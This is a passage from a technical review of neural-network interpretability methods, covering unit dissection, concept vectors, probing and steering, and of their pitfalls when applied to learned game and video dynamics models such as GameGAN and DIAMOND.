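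Some objects are harder to remove than others. By ablating the optimised set of 20 units for each object type, Bau and colleagues could erase most of the people, curtains and windows from generated conference rooms, but tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms, and in some scenes the generator replaced them with similar-looking objects such as paintings.

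Bau and colleagues suppose that the difficulty of removing an object depends on how optional it is in the scenes the generator learned from. Conference rooms always have chairs, for example, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. The idea is appealing, but they did not test it. The generator might also have more units devoted to an object that appears in nearly every training picture, so removing 20 would leave more of the object behind.

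Bau and colleagues could also add objects, but only in some places. They switched on 20 door units at a single position in layer 4 of the church generator. On buildings, this produced doors whose size, alignment and colour suited the wall around them, even though the activations were the same each time. The best place for a new door was one that already had a window. The change had almost no effect in the sky or on a tree. They confirmed this pattern by trying every position in 10,000 images.

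Whether switching on the door units produces a door depends on the later layers. The 2018 team traced the change through the network and found that it grew until layer 12, and that its effect on the last feature layer was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. They do not know how the network suppresses the door elsewhere. The label "door units" therefore means that switching them on makes a door likely where one would fit. An experimenter who tried the units only in the sky would have wrongly concluded from the negative result that they had nothing to do with doors.

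### Units that spoil the picture

Bau and colleagues also found units that cause visible flaws without using the list of concepts. A person looked through the ten images that most strongly activated each unit in layer 4 of a bedroom generator, and could pick out 20 units associated with flaws in about ten minutes. Setting these "artifact" units to zero lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better). Removing 20 random units the same way left the FID at 43.17, so setting units to zero does not in itself help or harm. Human judges preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% when random units were removed.

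The experimenters measured the improvement on 10,000 images in which the artifact units were highly active, so it applies to bad pictures in particular. The 2019 summary gives different figures for the same test (a drop from 52.87 to 32.11) without explaining why, but they support the same conclusion. A partly automatic version, which ranked units by the FID of the pictures that activate them most, also worked and identified 10 of the 20 units that people had chosen.

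This is perhaps the most practical result for people who work on dynamics models. Predicted video has its own typical flaws, and one could look for the units that cause them without first working out what every other unit means.

### One number for one attribute

Later work on a different generator supports a stronger form of the view. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied StyleGAN2, in which every channel has a "style parameter", a single number that sets how strongly the channel varies across the whole picture. In a portrait generator, changing one of these numbers often changed one visible attribute and left the rest of the face unchanged. Four channels affected the ear, for instance, separately controlling whether it was visible, its shape and whether it had an earring.

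To find channels with a local effect, Wu and colleagues computed which pixels would change if a channel's style parameter changed slightly, and compared those pixels with the regions labeled by a segmentation network. They counted a channel as local if one region, such as hair or mouth, was the best match in most of 1,000 images and at least twice as often as any other region. Of the 6,048 channels that act on feature maps, 1,871 (31%) met both criteria. Most of these were in the middle layers, as in the Progressive GANs.

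The study also includes the closest equivalent for a generator of the rotation test on AlexNet, in which single units matched far more concepts than random mixtures did. StyleGAN2 computes its style parameters from 512 earlier numbers, each of which influences many channels. Wu and colleagues scored both sets of numbers on two scales from 0 to 1, using 31 portrait attributes such as grey hair and smiling. On the first scale, which measures whether each number relates to only one attribute, the style parameters scored 0.75 and the earlier numbers 0.54. On the second, which measures whether each attribute depends on only one number, the scores were 0.87 and 0.57.

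Individual channels in this generator have more separate meanings than the mixed code they come from. This may be partly because the architecture gives each channel its own control, and a network without such controls might separate meanings less cleanly. The other 69% of the channels have no consistent local effect. Even among the ten most local channels for each region, Wu and colleagues judged that between four and ten controlled something meaningful, and they call this judgement subjective. A style parameter also acts on the whole picture, so it can't be used to put a door at a chosen spot, as the church generator's units can.

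### Why one unit is rarely enough

The Progressive GAN results don't support the simplest version of the view, in which each concept has its own unit. In the dining-room generator, 31 units of layer 3 match tables or parts of tables, and in the living-room generator, 65 units of layer 4 match sofas. Even removing the best 20 tree units left nearly half of the tree pixels.

Bau and colleagues used the activity of unit 314 in the kitchen generator, which matches windows, to predict whether a picture would contain a large window. On equal numbers of pictures with and without large windows, a simple threshold on the unit's activity was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the generator also drew large windows while unit 314 was inactive, so other units must be able to draw them. A unit can also match only part of an object. A conference-room generator has separate units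 for a person's head and body, and a complete person needs both.

Bau himself calls the idea that one neuron represents one concept a "simplistic proposal", and notes that most neuroscientists now think the brain spreads its concepts over many cells. The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that many units are fairly specific to one concept and that a concept depends on a group of them. This weaker claim is usually enough for editing a picture or explaining how the network produced its trees.

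The search for door units produces a weight for each of the 512 units in a layer, and a list of weights like this is a direction. This brings the single-unit view closer to its main rival, the view that meaning belongs to directions. The two views differ mainly in whether most of the weights can be zero.

Even in the best layer in the table, half the units have no label. Some of them surely respond to something that the list has no word for, as the letterbox unit does. Others may combine several concepts or do something that isn't visible in the image. The interventions reveal little about these units because the experimenters chose units linked to a known object or a visible flaw. Researchers can therefore explain much of how a generator places trees without knowing what half the layer does.

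### From one picture to the next frame

All these tests use single still images. The generator makes each image from new random numbers, without an earlier frame or an action as input. Its units can show where it will draw a tree, but its training doesn't require them to carry any information about where the tree will be next.

There is still some reason to expect object units in a network that learns from video. Bau remarks that his generators were never shown tree branches swaying in the wind, yet they learned to treat trees separately from buildings. Video also shows how things move, which gives a network another basis for separating them. Bau and colleagues suggested in 2018 that their method could be applied to other generative models, but they did not try it on one that predicts future observations.

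The average causal effect would need changes first, because it counts the pixels that belong to a concept and ignores their position. Suppose that switching on a set of units makes a predicted airplane taxi 20 pixels further along the runway without changing its size. The frame contains as many airplane pixels as before, so the measured effect on "airplane" is zero, even if the units completely control the airplane's motion. An experimenter would have to compare the airplane's position in the predictions with the units on and off, over enough frames to distinguish a change of speed from a single jump.

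Switching a unit off is also harder to define when the network runs more than once per image. A GAN generates an image in one pass, but a diffusion model such as DIAMOND runs the same network several times for each frame, so a unit could be switched off in some passes or in all of them. In a rollout, the experimenter also has to choose whether to switch the units off at one step or at every step. If switching them off at one step removes an airplane that returns two frames later, the units may have been the wrong ones, or the model may have restored the airplane from earlier frames still in its input.

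The door experiment suggests that adding objects would be even harder. The church generator suppressed doors that did not fit their surroundings. For a dynamics model, the surroundings include earlier frames, and airplanes do not normally appear on an empty runway from one frame to the next. A model that has learned this might suppress an inserted airplane even when the experimenter has found the right units and the right place.

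## Dissecting a learned game simulator, and where its concept labels come from

GameGAN uses the same kind of adversarial training as a church generator, but it produces each frame of a game from the frames before it, while a church generator makes each picture independently. In *Learning to Simulate Dynamic Environments with GameGAN*, Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained it to imitate Pac-Man using only recorded frames and the key the player pressed at each one, without access to the game's code. A person can then play the imitation, with GameGAN drawing a new frame after each key press.

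### How GameGAN produces a frame

In the version of Pac-Man that Kim and colleagues used for most of their measurements, the screen shows 7 by 7 cells of a 14-by-14 maze and stays centred on Pac-Man. Each frame is 84 by 84 pixels, so each cell is 12 pixels wide. A separate game-playing program supplied 45,000 recorded episodes of at least 18 frames, and GameGAN learned from 40,000 of them.

The model has three parts: a dynamics engine, a memory and a rendering engine. The dynamics engine keeps a latent state h of 512 numbers and a second list of the same length, c, as a longer-term store. At each step, an encoder turns the current frame into a list of numbers, s. The engine combines the previous h with the key press, 32 random numbers and whatever it reads from memory to give another list, v. It then computes

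c(t) = f ⊙ c(t−1) + i ⊙ tanh(W₁v + W₂s)

h(t) = o ⊙ tanh(c(t))

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. The lists f, i and o hold values between 0 and 1, which the engine also computes from v and s. They set how much of the old store to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the result to pass on. The random numbers leave room for events that the key press does not determine, such as the ghosts' moves.

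The memory keeps the maze consistent when Pac-Man returns to a place he has left. During training, it is a 39 by 39 grid with 512 numbers at each position, and the model reads and writes around one position at a time. Each key press shifts that position by a learned amount, and a learned gate can cancel the shift, for instance when a wall blocks the way. Kim and colleagues found that pressing "right" shifted the position left, and pressing "left" shifted it right. This doesn't impair the model, because the shifts only have to be consistent. An experimenter who assumed that the memory's directions matched the player's would get the left and right labels backwards.

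The rendering engine turns the state into the next frame. In its simple version, a linear layer spreads the 512 numbers over a 7-by-7 grid with 512 channels, and further layers enlarge the grid to a full picture. The more elaborate version draws one picture from the memory and one from the latent state, and blends them with two masks:

x(t+1) = η₁ ⊙ X₁ + η₂ ⊙ X₂

Training penalizes the model if the picture it draws from a place in memory changes between visits. Walls therefore end up in this first picture, and ghosts and food in the second.

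Three other networks evaluate GameGAN's output during training. One checks whether a single frame looks real, another whether a pair of frames fits the key press, and a third whether a sequence of up to 18 frames looks real. The church generator was trained with only the first kind of check. GameGAN is also penalized for implausible movement, so training should favor units that carry information about motion.

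The imitation is good but imperfect. In the official version of the game, the imitated ghosts chase Pac-Man, then turn purple and run away after he eats a capsule. In the modified version, Kim and colleagues trained game-playing agents entirely inside the simulator and tested them in the real game. The agents scored 1.13 on average, compared with −0.20 for random play and 3.02 for an agent trained in the real game. Agents trained in a simpler GameGAN without the memory did better, averaging 1.99. The full model sometimes let agents walk through walls, and they learned to run into walls, which often got them killed in the real game. Matching units to walls would not reveal this fault, because a unit could cover every wall on the screen even if the model let agents walk through them.

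### Which parts an overlap score can reach

Only some of GameGAN's activations form a map of the screen. The sizes below, from the supplement by Kim and colleagues, are for Pac-Man.

| Part | Form of its activations | Can one lay them over the screen? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Grids of 64 channels, shrinking to 8 by 8 positions | Yes, over the current frame |
| Dynamics engine | Two lists of 512 numbers | No |
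| Memory | 39 by 39 places, 512 numbers each | No, the grid represents places in the maze |
| Rendering engine (simple version) | Grids that start at 7 by 7 positions with 512 channels | Yes, over the next frame |

Network dissection can therefore run on the parts that resemble a classifier and an image generator, but not on the part that computes what happens next.

Liu's MIT master's thesis, *Understanding Vision-based Dynamics Models* (2021), applied network dissection to vision-based models that predict dynamics, according to its abstract, which gives GameGAN as an example of such a model. Liu inspected individual neurons in the convolutional layers and changed their outputs "to understand their effect on the representation". The thesis also extends the method to fully connected layers, an extension the abstract describes as theoretical. Liu's supervisor, Antonio Torralba, co-authored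 both the original network dissection paper and the GameGAN paper.

The abstract is evidence that a researcher can carry out the procedure on a dynamics model, but it includes no IoU scores to show how well the labels fit, and it doesn't report how many units were labelled or which concepts matched. An effect on the representation is also weaker evidence than an effect on the predicted frame, because the change may have no effect on later layers.

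*Reading the Room* (2026) later found such a gap between the two effects when it removed a direction, rather than a single unit, from the state of a recurrent world model. It compared this with removing random directions, 50 of them in the main test, in each of five independently trained models. In all five, removing the chosen direction changed a probe-based measure far more than removing random ones did, but its effect on next-step prediction error could not be distinguished from theirs. The probe-based measure alone would have made the chosen direction look more important to the prediction than the evidence warrants.

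Zhang intervened on tokens instead of units in IRIS, the token-based Atari model, and found that ablating tokens containing game objects had a disproportionate effect. This shows which parts of the screen matter to the prediction, but it doesn't label any units.

### One number in place of a map

A neuron in a fully connected layer has a single activation for the whole input, so it has no active region to compare with the outline of a ghost. A replacement for IoU requires a label for each frame instead of each pixel.

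IoU is calculated over whole frames in almost the same way as over pixels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat most tests of a unit's label as a comparison of two lists of equal length, one of activations and one of labels. An entry can stand for a pixel, a word or a whole image. For a fully connected unit and the concept "ghost visible", IoU is the number of frames in which the unit is active and a ghost is visible, divided by the number in which at least one of these is true.

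Finding a label that varies is harder. Pac-Man is in the centre of every frame, so a unit that is always active has a perfect IoU for "Pac-Man", and correlation with that label is undefined because the label never changes. Useful labels would be ones that change between frames, such as the distance to the nearest ghost or whether a wall blocks Pac-Man from moving left.

The score must also penalise labels that are too broad or too narrow. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit responds only to the dogs and the cat. If people check only the pictures that activate the unit, "animal" does as well as "pet", because all three show animals. But the IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

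They turned this idea into two tests. The first removes correct labels at random, and the second adds extra labels. A sound score should fall in both cases. Of 18 scores, only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests. Passing is a minimum requirement and doesn't make a score reliable in every use.

The result counts against labeling units by AUC, as *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) does. AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. It needs neither masks nor an activation threshold, so it would suit fully connected layers, but it is too lenient when a concept is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 frames show a purple ghost and that a unit has one high value on those 20 and one low value on the rest. Its AUC is 1. If half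 of the 20 labels are missing, the AUC falls only to 0.995, while the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

The choice of measure can change a unit's label. In one example in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, choosing the label by IoU gives "car", while AUC gives "ocean". Correlation is probably the better starting point for game frames because it passed both tests and can use graded labels such as distance or speed, although it can miss nonlinear relationships.

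No score of this kind can recover the lost information about location. When Pac-Man eats a capsule, the ghosts turn purple and flee. "Purple ghosts", "fleeing ghosts" and "capsule recently eaten" are then true in nearly the same frames, so a unit that matches one will match all three. A feature map could at least show whether the activity is on the ghosts. For a fully connected unit, the experimenter would need frames in which only some of the three are true, perhaps from an edited game in which the ghosts turn purple but keep chasing.

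One can also build a map from the unit's effects, as StyleSpace does for style parameters. The same calculation would work for each of GameGAN's 512 state numbers. The label would then describe what the unit changes in the next frame, which may differ from what makes the unit active.

### Which frame the label describes

An object has only one position in a still image, but a dynamics model deals with at least two frames, and the object may have moved between them.

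For example, if an object 8 pixels wide moves 4 pixels sideways, its old and new positions overlap by 4 pixels and together span 12, so their IoU is 4/12, or 1/3. A unit that marked the object's current position perfectly would score 1 against the current frame but only 1/3 against the next. If the object moved 8 pixels or more, the second score would be 0.

Concept labels for GameGAN's encoder should come from the current frame, which is its only input, and labels for the rendering engine should come from the frame it is about to draw. In a model that doesn't separate these stages so cleanly, an experimenter could score every unit against both the current frame and the next one. A unit that matches moving objects better in the next frame is a good candidate for part of the prediction. Stationary scenery can't be used in this test because it gives the same score in both frames.

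Coarse feature maps weaken the comparison. Each position in the last grid of GameGAN's encoder covers about 10 pixels of the frame in each direction, so a 4-pixel movement may barely change the map.

The camera also makes the label "moving" ambiguous. The view in the modified Pac-Man follows the player, so the walls slide across the screen while Pac-Man stays in the middle. The label would apply to the walls if it means changing position on the screen, but to Pac-Man if it means changing position in the maze. Dissection results for "moving" would be impossible to interpret without knowing which definition the labels used.

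### Masks from a network trained on photographs

The easiest way to get masks is to run an existing segmentation network on the frames. This takes little more than computing time, because other people have already labelled the photographs used to train the network. But as *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) points out, such a network can only identify concepts in its training labels. Labels for rooms and streets will include "wall" but not the capsule that makes ghosts run away.

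A more serious problem is that the segmentation network may mislabel images with high confidence. In an appendix to their 2018 study of image generators, Bau and colleagues dissected an older generator, a WGAN-GP, that produced distorted pictures of bedrooms. The segmentation network mislabeled these pictures, so the dissection matched some units to "sky", "ground" and "building".

Bau and colleagues removed many of these false labels using the per-unit FID, which they had also used to find artifact units. They excluded every unit with an FID of 55 or more. They note that the right cut-off depends on the kind of image.

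This filter would not protect the dissection of a game simulator from wrong concept labels. It measures how far generated pictures are from the real examples that the generator should imitate, which for GameGAN are frames of Pac-Man. Perfect imitations of those frames would pass the filter, but they would still be unlike any photograph in the segmentation network's training set, and the network could mislabel all of them. A better precaution is to run the network first on real game frames in which the objects' positions are known, and to drop any concept that it detects unreliably.

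The problem can also grow during a rollout. If the predicted frames become blurry or distorted, the segmentation network may stop recognising an object that is still there. A unit that still detects the object would then seem to have stopped detecting it, because the labels are wrong.

### Labels from the game itself

The program that runs a game stores exact information about it, such as where each ghost is, which way it is heading and how long the capsule's effect will last. Zhang and Joseph and colleagues got their labels from sources like this. A graphics engine can often also output an exact mask for each object.

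Getting labels this way requires access to the game's program and some engineering for each new game. Kim and colleagues designed GameGAN to learn without such access, so an experimenter might need more information to explain the model than the model needed to learn the game. The method doesn't work for ordinary video, which has no underlying program.

Even a complete set of variables omits concepts that the programmers had no reason to store. A Pac-Man program has to store the ghosts' positions but doesn't need a variable for "cornered". Someone could define "cornered" as having ghosts on every open path and compute it from the positions, but the dissection would then depend on that definition.

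The game's variables also stop matching the picture once GameGAN begins a rollout. Kim and colleagues chose this version of Pac-Man partly because its ghosts and layouts are highly random. If an experimenter gives the real game and GameGAN the same starting frame and the same key presses, the ghosts will probably be in different places after a few steps, even if neither version has made a mistake. The labels therefore have to come from the generated frames, because the real game's variables don't record where GameGAN has drawn its ghosts.

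A simple colour rule can sometimes supply them. To test whether the maze stays the same, Kim and colleagues moved Pac-Man a number of random steps away from a starting point and brought him back by the reverse route. They counted every blue pixel as wall and calculated

d = (pixels that are wall in only one of the two frames) / (wall pixels in the first frame + 1)

In the real game d is 0, and for two random frames of the same episode it averages 1.17. The rule takes almost no effort to apply and works on generated frames. It suits this test because the maze version has no ghosts, but it can only label concepts that have their own colour, and it fails if the model generates the wrong colour.

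GameGAN's rendering masks are another source of labels that needs no manual annotation, since they already divide the picture into static and dynamic parts. The dynamic part includes food, which never moves but disappears when Pac-Man eats it. Because the network under examination produces the masks, they can't independently check what its units represent.

### Labels from people and from text

People can outline objects in frames or name units directly, and the two methods take different amounts of work. GameGAN's training recordings contain at least 720,000 frames (40,000 episodes of at least 18 frames each), far too many to outline by hand. But Bau and colleagues measured IoU on samples of 1,000 pictures, and outlining the ghosts in 1,000 simple frames is feasible. Other experimenters could reuse those outlines for every unit and every model of the same game.

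Names for units don't carry over to a newly trained network in this way, so each network needs a new set of descriptions. One layer of the living-room generator required 3,728 short descriptions for its 512 units. But people can supply names that are on no existing list, as they did for the unit that responds to letterbox bars. They can only name what the pictures show, and highlighted stills don't reliably show a ghost's speed. Short clips would show its direction and perhaps whether it is fast or slow, but few people could estimate its speed in pixels per frame.

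Automatic descriptions avoid this labour. CLIP-Dissect, for example, requires no additional training. But it relies on CLIP, an image-and-text model, and frames from a single game differ much less than the images CLIP usually compares. A description such as "arcade game" would fit the frames that most strongly activate any given GameGAN unit. Raters who saw only those frames would have to accept it, just as they would accept "animal" for the pet unit.

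An experimenter can catch such empty descriptions by scoring them on all frames, including those where the unit is inactive. "Arcade game" would then score no better than chance, because it is equally true of every frame. This scoring helps reject bad descriptions but doesn't produce good ones, and a description of a whole picture still can't specify where an object is or where it is going.

### Objects smaller than the threshold allows

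Even with exact masks, a top-1% threshold puts an especially low ceiling on IoU for tiny objects, and many objects in games are tiny.

Suppose that a ball covers 2 pixels of a 64-by-64 frame and appears in every frame. The frame has 4,096 pixels, so a unit with a top-1% threshold is active on about 41 of them on average. Even if the active pixels always include the ball, the IoU can't exceed 2/41, or about 0.05, which is barely above the 0.04 cut-off for a label. A unit that missed a fifth of the ball's pixels would score 0.039 and remain unlabelled. If the ball appeared in only half of the frames, the limit would drop to about 0.024, and no unit could receive the label "ball".

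Bau and colleagues used a separate threshold for each concept in image generators. Doing the same here removes this limit, but the coarse feature map creates another. If the unit has an 8-by-8 feature map, each position covers 64 pixels of the frame. When one whole position is active, the IoU with the two-pixel ball is at most 2/64, or 0.03. A stricter threshold can shrink the active patch, but only toward the centre of the position, and the ball may be near the edge.

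A better remedy is to reduce the mask to the size of the feature map. In the same example, the ball occupies one of 64 positions (ignoring frames where it straddles two), and the top-1% threshold makes 0.64 positions active per frame on average, so the best possible IoU is 0.64. However, the label is less precise because it only places the ball within an 8-by-8-pixel square, and the ball could often move 4 pixels and stay in the same square.

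### Why velocity has no mask

A single frame shows a ball's outline but not its velocity. For example, a ball 30 pixels from the left edge could be 26, 30 or 34 pixels from it in the next frame, for velocities of −4, 0 or +4 pixels per frame. The current frame can be identical in all three cases, so no segmentation network could tell them apart from that frame alone.

An experimenter who has the neighbouring frames can partly address this by outlining the ball only when it moves left. If it moves left in half the frames, and ignoring the limits due to the threshold, a unit that always marks the ball would score 1 for "ball" and 0.5 for "ball moving left", while a unit that marks the ball only when it moves left would have the opposite scores. Dissection could therefore find units for direction if someone adds such concepts to the list.

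Speed is less convenient because it is continuous, so any division into "slow" and "fast" is arbitrary. The method also assumes that the unit is active where the ball is, but a network could just as well store the ball's speed in a number that has no position.

GameGAN's design makes this likely. Its encoder receives one frame at a time, so no encoder unit can represent velocity unless something in that frame shows it. The rendering engine needs the objects' new positions to draw the next frame, but not their velocities. Information from earlier frames reaches the prediction through the dynamics engine and, where the model has one, the memory, which the training penalty reserves mainly for things that stay the same. If GameGAN tracks a ghost's velocity, it most likely does so in the numbers of the dynamics engine, where overlap scores don't apply.

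One could use the game's own variables to search the engine's 512 numbers, for example by recording every ghost's velocity over thousands of frames and correlating it with each number. A strong correlation would identify a candidate unit for ablation. A weak correlation would be harder to interpret, because the engine could represent velocity accurately through a combination of many numbers, even if none of them tracks it closely.

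## The view that concepts are directions across many units

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's activations, and that the concept's strength is how far the activations extend along that direction. Under this hypothesis, it is normal for a network to store a quantity, such as a ghost's velocity in GameGAN, across many units. A unit with a clear label is a special case in which nearly all of the direction's components are zero. If the hypothesis is correct, classifier methods should carry over to dynamics models as long as they look for directions instead of units.

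### Why one unit may serve several concepts

Suppose a layer has two units and must represent a ball's position, b, and a paddle's position, p. It could store b + p in one unit and b − p in the other. Each unit then responds to both objects, so neither "ball" nor "paddle" is a good label for it. The layer still preserves both positions, because half the sum of the two units' values is b and half their difference is p. The next layer begins by computing weighted sums, so it can recover either position as easily as if each had its own unit.

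A layer can represent more concepts than it has units if the concepts rarely occur together. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can represent three concepts with two units. When one concept is present at strength 1, a weighted sum along its direction gives 1, and sums along the other two directions give −0.5, which a threshold at zero removes. This becomes unreliable when concepts occur together. If one is present at strength 1 and another at strength 0.4, the sums along their directions are 0.8 and −0.1, so the threshold removes the weaker concept. Each unit responds to at least two of the concepts, so dissection would find no unit specific to one concept in this layer.

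*Net2Vec* (2018) raised this possibility for image classifiers. It examined whether many different concepts share a filter and measured how combinations of filters encode objects and their parts.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to find the direction for a concept and test whether a classifier's decision depends on it. To find the direction for "striped", an experimenter collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations of one layer. In some of the experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The experimenter then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the vector of length one perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary.

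The next step is to see whether stripes matter to the decision "zebra". Let a be the layer's activations for a photograph x, and let h(a) be the score that the rest of the network computes for "zebra". The sensitivity is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along v:

S(x) = [ h(a + εv) − h(a) ] / ε, for a very small ε

Kim and colleagues calculate S for every zebra photograph and report the share for which it is positive:

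TCAV score = (zebra photographs with S > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

If the push raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is 0.8. A TCAV score of 0.5 means the push raises the zebra score as often as it lowers it.

The procedure always returns a direction, even if the "concept" is a random set of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. Red for fire engines and stripes for zebras were among the concepts that passed.

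The method suits dynamics models better than overlap scores do in one respect, because it needs a label for each picture but no outlines, and it works on any list of activations. It could therefore run on the part of GameGAN that has no map of the screen. It can also contrast two concepts directly. For example, an experimenter could compare clips of a ball moving left with clips of a ball moving right, so that the presence of the ball would not separate the two sets. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies such vectors to VideoMAE, a video encoder.

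The direction captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples, which may not be the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the "CEO" examples contained suits and ties.

### A number to replace the class score

A dynamics model has no zebra score, so h must be another number computed from the prediction. In a model that predicts tokens, h could be the log-probability of a particular token at a particular place. In a model that predicts frames, it could be the ball's measured horizontal position in the next frame. In a model that predicts only latent states, it could be the output of a second probe applied to the predicted state.

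The number should be able to rise or fall, as the zebra score does, so that it shows whether pushing the activations along the "ball further right" direction moves the predicted ball right or left.

Measuring an object's position also requires the model to draw the object. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, planned to test internal edits on Breakout in three game models: DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM. Their detector found the ball in 86.4% of the frames that DIAMOND predicted, in 5.1% of STORM's and in none of DreamerV3's, so they dropped the game. (The STORM model came from an interrupted training run.)

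Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, offer the most exact replacement for the class score. They train models on worlds that they simulate themselves, so they can make the same change in the simulator and in the model. Moving a disc in the simulator gives the observation that the edited model ought to predict. Their Edit Index is

(distance to the unedited outcome − distance to the edited outcome) / (sum of the two distances)

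where both distances start from the model's prediction and include only the parts of the observation that should change. The index is +1 if the prediction matches the edited world and −1 if it matches the original one. A second score, Edit Fidelity, measures how much closer the whole prediction comes to the edited world, from 0 for no improvement to 1 for a perfect match. Both scores need a simulator that one can edit, which rules out ordinary video.

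### From Othello to Atari

Probing a model for a state and then editing that state became prominent with work on the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, now known as Othello-GPT, on sequences of Othello moves without ever showing it a board. Brodjian and colleagues recount that probes could still recover the state of the board from the model's activations, and that edits based on those probes shifted its predictions toward moves that were legal on the edited board.

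Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe was sufficient if the labels described each piece as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move. Because the players alternate, a black piece is "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next. To get from ownership to colour, a probe must therefore combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. A poor score for "black" could have led someone to conclude that the model had no linear representation of the board.

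Zhang applied this approach to IRIS and DIAMOND, which predict Atari games from images. Zhang ran 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong through the models, recorded the activations at every layer and took the labels from the games' memory. For each labeled quantity, Zhang trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear one, and tested both on frames not used in training. The R² values below are for the best layer.

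| Probe | Breakout: ball, horizontal | Breakout: ball, vertical | Breakout: paddle | Pong: ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | not given |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 0.98 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Zhang plots the scores for the two paddles in Pong without stating numbers. Zhang suggests the ball is easier to read in Pong because the screen has no bricks and fewer objects.

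The nonlinear probes do only slightly better than the linear ones, and Zhang concludes that both models represent the game in an approximately linear way. This conclusion is reasonable for IRIS, where the gap between the two kinds of probe is at most 0.06. In DIAMOND, the gap for the ball's horizontal position is 0.10, although it falls to 0.04 when both probes are applied to the bottleneck, the network's narrowest point.

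The two models differ in where the information is. In IRIS, the score for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout is almost the same at every layer of the transformer, between 0.84 and 0.85. In DIAMOND, it rises to 0.78 at the last stage before the bottleneck, peaks at 0.81 in the bottleneck and declines afterwards. DIAMOND has skip connections, which pass detail directly from early layers to late ones. Zhang hypothesises that only the bottleneck has to summarise the scene, because the detail can bypass it. The decline is much weaker in Pong, where one late layer that scores −0.27 in Breakout scores 0.95.

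### What the predictor adds

The near-perfect paddle scores are the least informative in the table. A linear probe predicts the paddle's position just as well from the raw pixels, so a model that only copied the image would score as well. The probe works on raw pixels because the paddle moves along a single row at the bottom of the screen, and a weighted sum of that row's pixels gives its position.

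The ball is a better test, because the linear probe on pixels fails. But IRIS consists of two networks, and the tokeniser, which compresses single frames and predicts nothing, already gives 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position. The transformer, which does the predicting, raises this only to 0.85. Zhang interprets the small gain as a sign that the tokeniser handles where things are and the transformer handles how they change. That may be right, but the probes don't test whether the transformer handles change. The result mainly shows that an image compressor encodes the ball's position along a direction, which one could have learned from an image model.

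Zhang also compared the models with a randomly initialised one, which scored between −1.14 and −1.22 on every quantity. It is puzzling that this control fails even on the paddle, because an untrained network usually passes on much of its input. In most of the disc worlds that Brodjian and colleagues built, a nonlinear probe on an untrained transformer scored within 0.03 of the same probe on the trained one. Because Zhang's control fails so broadly, outscoring it is weak evidence that training created the ball's direction.

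### Pushing along a direction

A probe is trained separately from the model, so it may detect a correlation that the model doesn't use, as Lee and colleagues caution. Zhang therefore also steered IRIS along the probes' directions, and reports results for only layer 5 in Breakout.

Larger pushes changed the prediction more, as measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when the token probabilities with and without the push are identical and grows as they diverge. The correlation between push size and KL divergence was 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. Zhang takes this to confirm that the model uses these directions.

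The correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the push for small pushes in almost any direction. For evenly spaced pushes starting from zero, the correlation between their sizes and their squares is about 0.97, so a direction with no connection to the ball could produce the same figure. Ruling this out would require a comparison with equally hard pushes along random directions, which Zhang does not report. The study's controls (raw pixels, a random model and shuffled labels) all concern the probes.

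At the same push strength, the paddle direction changed the prediction about 16 times as much as the ball directions did (0.033 against 0.002). Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle. But equal pushes along two directions don't necessarily correspond to equal movements on the screen. The paddle push could be equivalent to moving the paddle across half the court, and the ball push to moving the ball by a pixel.

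Zhang's token ablation has a related difficulty, because it identifies influential parts of the screen but isn't good evidence about the ball. Zhang replaced each of the 16 tokens of a Breakout frame in turn, using zeros, an average token or a random one, and the three versions ranked the tokens in nearly the same order. The most important token covers the score and some bricks, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. Zhang concludes that tokens containing objects matter disproportionately. Yet the effect of replacing a token correlates at about 0.56 with "ball distance" in Breakout. Read literally, this means tokens further from the ball tended to matter more. In Pong the correlation is only about 0.13.

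### What random directions reveal

Other work from 2026 shows how much the missing comparison can matter. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* tested a push meant to shift one object's position slightly in the model of two colliding objects. The resulting rollouts passed the accuracy test in all three trained copies of the model, but so did rollouts after a random push of the same size and rollouts with no push. Without those controls, the experimenters would have reported a success.

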